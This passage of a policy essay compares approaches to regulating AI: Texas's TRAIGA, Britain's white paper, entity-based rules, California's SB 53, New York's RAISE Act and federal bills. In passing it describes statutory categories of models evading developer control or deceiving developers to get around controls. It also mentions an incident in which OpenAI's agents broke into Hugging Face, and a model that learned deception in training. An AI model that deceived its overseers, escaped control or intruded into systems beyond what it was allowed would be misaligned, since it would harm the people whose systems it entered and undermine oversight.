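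This shows how much a law like TRAIGA depends on who enforces it. Paxton was running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, and Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action over Grok's deepfakes while California had opened an investigation. Texas voters have since elected an attorney general who has promised more regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. Companies may therefore face different enforcement in 2027 under the same text. Letting injured people sue would reduce this dependence on one office but would also lead to more lawsuits, some of them weak.

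### Britain's outcomes without a statute

The British white paper of March 2023 promised to regulate AI by its outcomes, but it created no regulator and no legal duties. It set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge a decision, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. Ministers expected to introduce a law later, if necessary, requiring regulators to consider the principles.

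This had advantages over a list of high-risk uses. Officials could start immediately, and each regulator knew its own industry. In February 2024 the government asked regulators to publish their plans for AI and announced £10 million to improve their expertise. But the principles did not oblige companies to do anything. A person with a complaint still had to find an existing law that covered it and prove whatever that law required.

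The approach has worked best in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office audited providers of AI recruitment tools and reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations. No applicant had to sue or even know that software had ranked her. However, the regulator could do this because data protection law already gave it authority over personal data, and it might well have done the same audits without a white paper.

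No such regulator covered the sixteen-year-old's conversation, because Parliament had divided regulators' powers by type of service. The government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. After the Grok scandal, ministers proposed a new category of AI service under the Online Safety Act, although the white paper had rejected rules for whole technologies three years earlier.

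## Does regulating the developer or the model avoid the choice?

Legislators can also regulate the few companies that build the most capable AI, rather than particular uses or harms. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and members of Congress have put forward three proposals. Under such laws, nobody has to decide whether a chatbot is used for recruiting or companionship, and most duties apply before anyone is harmed.

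### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) call this approach *entity-based regulation*. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, where *frontier* AI means the most capable systems at any given time. They want a law to apply to a company because of its own characteristics. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the past year, or plans to in the current year.

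Their main argument is that products and uses change much faster than the companies behind them. Developers often replace their best models within months, and customers keep finding new uses for them, but only five to ten American companies were building frontier systems when the paper appeared. Legislators without technical training can also understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

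Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial companies according to their size, but it regulates medicines one product at a time. A medicine that left the factory safe does not usually become dangerous because of what its maker does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on the company continuing to watch for attacks and misuse. The comparison works less well for a model that anyone can download, since the developer can do little about the copies after release.

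Some dangers do not come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method from a careless company, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A rule that applies model by model would miss these. It would also have to define a "new" model, which is awkward because developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. A company-wide rule could require regular reports on whatever models the company has.

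A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. They are more worried that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers, in which case rules for the biggest companies would not be enough. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for the risks that remained.

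They also set aside narrow systems, which perform one task such as processing insurance claims or recognising faces, so their proposal would not cover a conventional CV-ranking tool. Randolph May's plan to regulate telecom companies by market power had a similar weakness. It would have missed Vonage, which had no market power when its customers could not reach 911.

The paper also doesn't specify the duties, which could range from publishing some information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. Entity-based regulation is therefore a theory about which companies a law covers, and legislators still have to decide what those companies must do.

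### Taking apart SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislators made that decision in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law.

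The table lists the main provisions, taken from the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended New York text published by the New York State Senate.

| Part | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Function or harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fullest duties if annual revenue is above $500 million | Same | Neither, except that the model must be general |
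| Main duty | Publish and follow a plan for managing the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage | Same | Harm |
| Duty on releasing a model | Publish its languages, intended uses and restrictions on use | Same | Neither |
| Duty after a serious incident | Report it within 15 days | Report it within 72 hours | Mostly harm |
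| Sanction trigger | Failing to publish or report, misleading the public, or breaking one's own plan: up to $1 million per violation | Same, but up to $3 million for later violations | Neither: a breach is enough |

SB 53's scope depends almost entirely on size. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The only functional requirement is that the model be adaptable to many tasks, so a company cannot avoid the law by arguing that its product fits no category.

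The two laws call the harm in the main duty *catastrophic risk*, and the number of casualties is only part of the definition. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
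- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of the harm therefore contains a short list of things a model might do. If a frontier model gave a hospital the wrong dose for a common drug and sixty patients died, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but the error would probably not count because it is not on the list.

SB 53's penalties do not depend on harm. If a model helped somebody kill sixty people with a chemical weapon, its developer would owe no penalty under SB 53 as long as it had published its plan, followed it and reported the deaths, though the families could still sue under ordinary tort law. A developer that never published a plan could be fined even if its model hurt nobody. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has some of the duties but does not face these fines.

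An earlier California bill, SB 1047, gave harm a larger role. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general seek damages if their failure to do so caused such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 still uses harm to define what companies must plan for, but does not make them pay damages for causing it.

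New York's law is closer to bank supervision. It is administered by an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and the office can write further reporting rules. A large developer must file a statement identifying its main owners before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement every two years. Large developers also share the cost of the office. These provisions apply to the company as a whole, regardless of how its models are used or whether they injure anyone.

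Both laws still leave some classification to companies. A developer must publish a new report when it "substantially" modifies a model, and its own plan describes how it decides whether a change is big enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid this difficulty over what counts as a "new" model.

Incident reporting also has a high threshold. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026, but the break-in alone would probably not have met the definition. Whether the incident was reportable would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and how.

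### Is computing power a good proxy for danger?

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models become particularly dangerous above 10^26 operations. The figure is a rough way to pick out the next generation of leading models. They accept proxies in general, since laws use them all the time, but they think this one is getting worse.

Their best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Many people had expected the company's next leading model to be much larger than GPT-4, but OpenAI instead trained o1 to reason about a question before answering. It performed better on many tasks when it had more time to think, and a threshold based on training does not count the computing power used while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A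 developer could also run a hundred small models together, each of them below the threshold.

Even the amount of computing used in training is hard to calculate, because training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, and developers use one model to generate training data for another. A law has to specify whether that computing counts. SB 53 settles part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It does not count the computing done when the model is used.

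Compute has some advantages as a test, though. A developer can estimate it before training starts, without predicting what customers will do with the model. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, considering whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only recommend changes, so legislators would have to vote for a new threshold.

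A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would be closer to the harm. But it would give developers a reason not to test for those abilities, because a developer that found its model could help make a weapon would bring itself under the law. Local Law 144 gave New York employers a similar reason to keep bad audit results private. A threshold based on size avoids this problem because running fewer safety tests does not change a company's compute or revenue.

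A revenue threshold would also miss a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. Such a laboratory could train a frontier model and still avoid SB 53's most extensive duties. The spending test in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover it, so spending is the better measure of who can build such models.

### Should the law reach uses instead?

People who favour regulating uses argue that developers should be free to experiment, and that the law should apply when someone uses a model in a way that could hurt people. The same model can write a children's story and rank CVs, but only the ranking can keep an applicant from getting a job. A rule on hiring would also cover ranking by a simple statistical formula, which SB 53 does not cover.

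Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the dangers they worry about most appear before anyone uses the model. If a model learned during training to deceive people, the business that bought it would have little chance of noticing and might be the victim, so a rule requiring that business to use the model responsibly would not help.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules on uses can be more burdensome, because many more people have to follow them. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators dropped in 2025 in favour of the narrower law on harmful intent. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or health care, and it defined "decision" so broadly that small steps towards one might count. They suggest that a small business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed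 an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. By their own account the bill exempted small businesses, but a medium-sized employer could have had the same problem.

That is a strong objection to HB 1709's wording but a weaker one to regulating uses in general. The European Commission's draft guidelines settle many borderline hiring cases one by one, which makes them very long. New York City's narrower wording probably let some employers exempt themselves.

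Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, rejects rules on both products and outcomes. He objects that liability accounts for the people a system injures but not those it helps. He also expects autonomous agents to make responsibility harder to assign, because an agent may work for many users at once or follow instructions too vague to make it anyone's representative. He thinks some harms are cumulative as well. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single product release caused it. Leicht would instead regulate inputs, including the companies, the computing power and the control of models.

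Leicht's complaint about liability is partly wrong, because American courts can weigh a design's benefits against its dangers, as California's do. The smartphone example doesn't favour his solution either. Even under a law that regulated phone makers by size, somebody would still have had to suspect the harm to teenagers and write a duty about it. Leicht accepts that his approach means tolerating "some preventable near-future harms", including some scams and job losses. He justifies this by the technology's large benefits, but the people harmed would include the rejected applicant and the patient with the rash, who may see few of those benefits.

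The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses may be justified, and Wang and colleagues, who prefer rules on uses, would allow technical thresholds for a few severe dangers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which harms a developer can find in the model itself and which depend on what a customer does with it. A developer can clearly find out whether a model will help with a nerve agent, but whether it produces a biased shortlist depends mostly on how the customer uses it.

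### Three proposals in Congress

None of the three federal proposals was law in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

All three target advanced AI rather than listed uses, so their scope is closer to SB 53's than to the EU's high-risk list. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also scaled duties in tiers based on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised that version.

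The proposals differ more in the duties they impose. Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

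The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's terms, the MONITOR Act treats a model like a medicine that needs approval, while the SAFE AI Act treats the developer more like a bank with resident inspectors.

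All three still require a judgment about harm when an official has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to block. Somebody must first specify which harms count, how likely they must be and how to test for them. Officials would be relying on a prediction, so they could act before anyone was injured, but a company could reasonably argue that the prediction was wrong.

The SAFE AI Act also contains a duty that depends on neither function nor harm. The regulator could require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. As with a speed limit, a company could break these requirements with a model that never hurt anyone.

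The SAFE AI Act's sanctions are the most varied. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, lists civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This harm-based trigger would fit the Hugging Face break-in much better than SB 53's reporting rule or Europe's product liability law does. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

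### What remains uncovered

Suppose a firm with six employees builds a hiring tool on a frontier model and sells it to an employer. SB 53 covers the model's developer, but the developer's plan is about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, so the law does not require the developer to check whether the model ranks women over fifty last. The six-person firm is not a frontier developer, even if it adjusts the model for recruitment, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. The employer only uses the tool, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class.

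A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law and on rules for hiring tools, such as New York City's. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause might help her if a court treated a biased ranking as an unintended action against a third party, but that would depend on the final wording.

These laws do little for the sixteen-year-old either. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count casualties in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides over a year, each in a separate conversation, each would presumably be its own incident with one death. Helping someone die by suicide is also not one of the three things on the list.

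These laws also do not cover some dangers of the kind they target. A specialised biology model that helped design a virus could be too small and narrow to count as a frontier model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

Legislators could extend the large developers' plans to cover discrimination. A developer could then test its model on sample CVs and might find a bias that would otherwise affect every hiring tool built on it. But the six-person firm writes the scoring instructions and the employer decides how many people to interview, so either can produce unfair results with a fair model. Both are too small to meet a size threshold, so a law that covered them would have to name hiring as the regulated activity.
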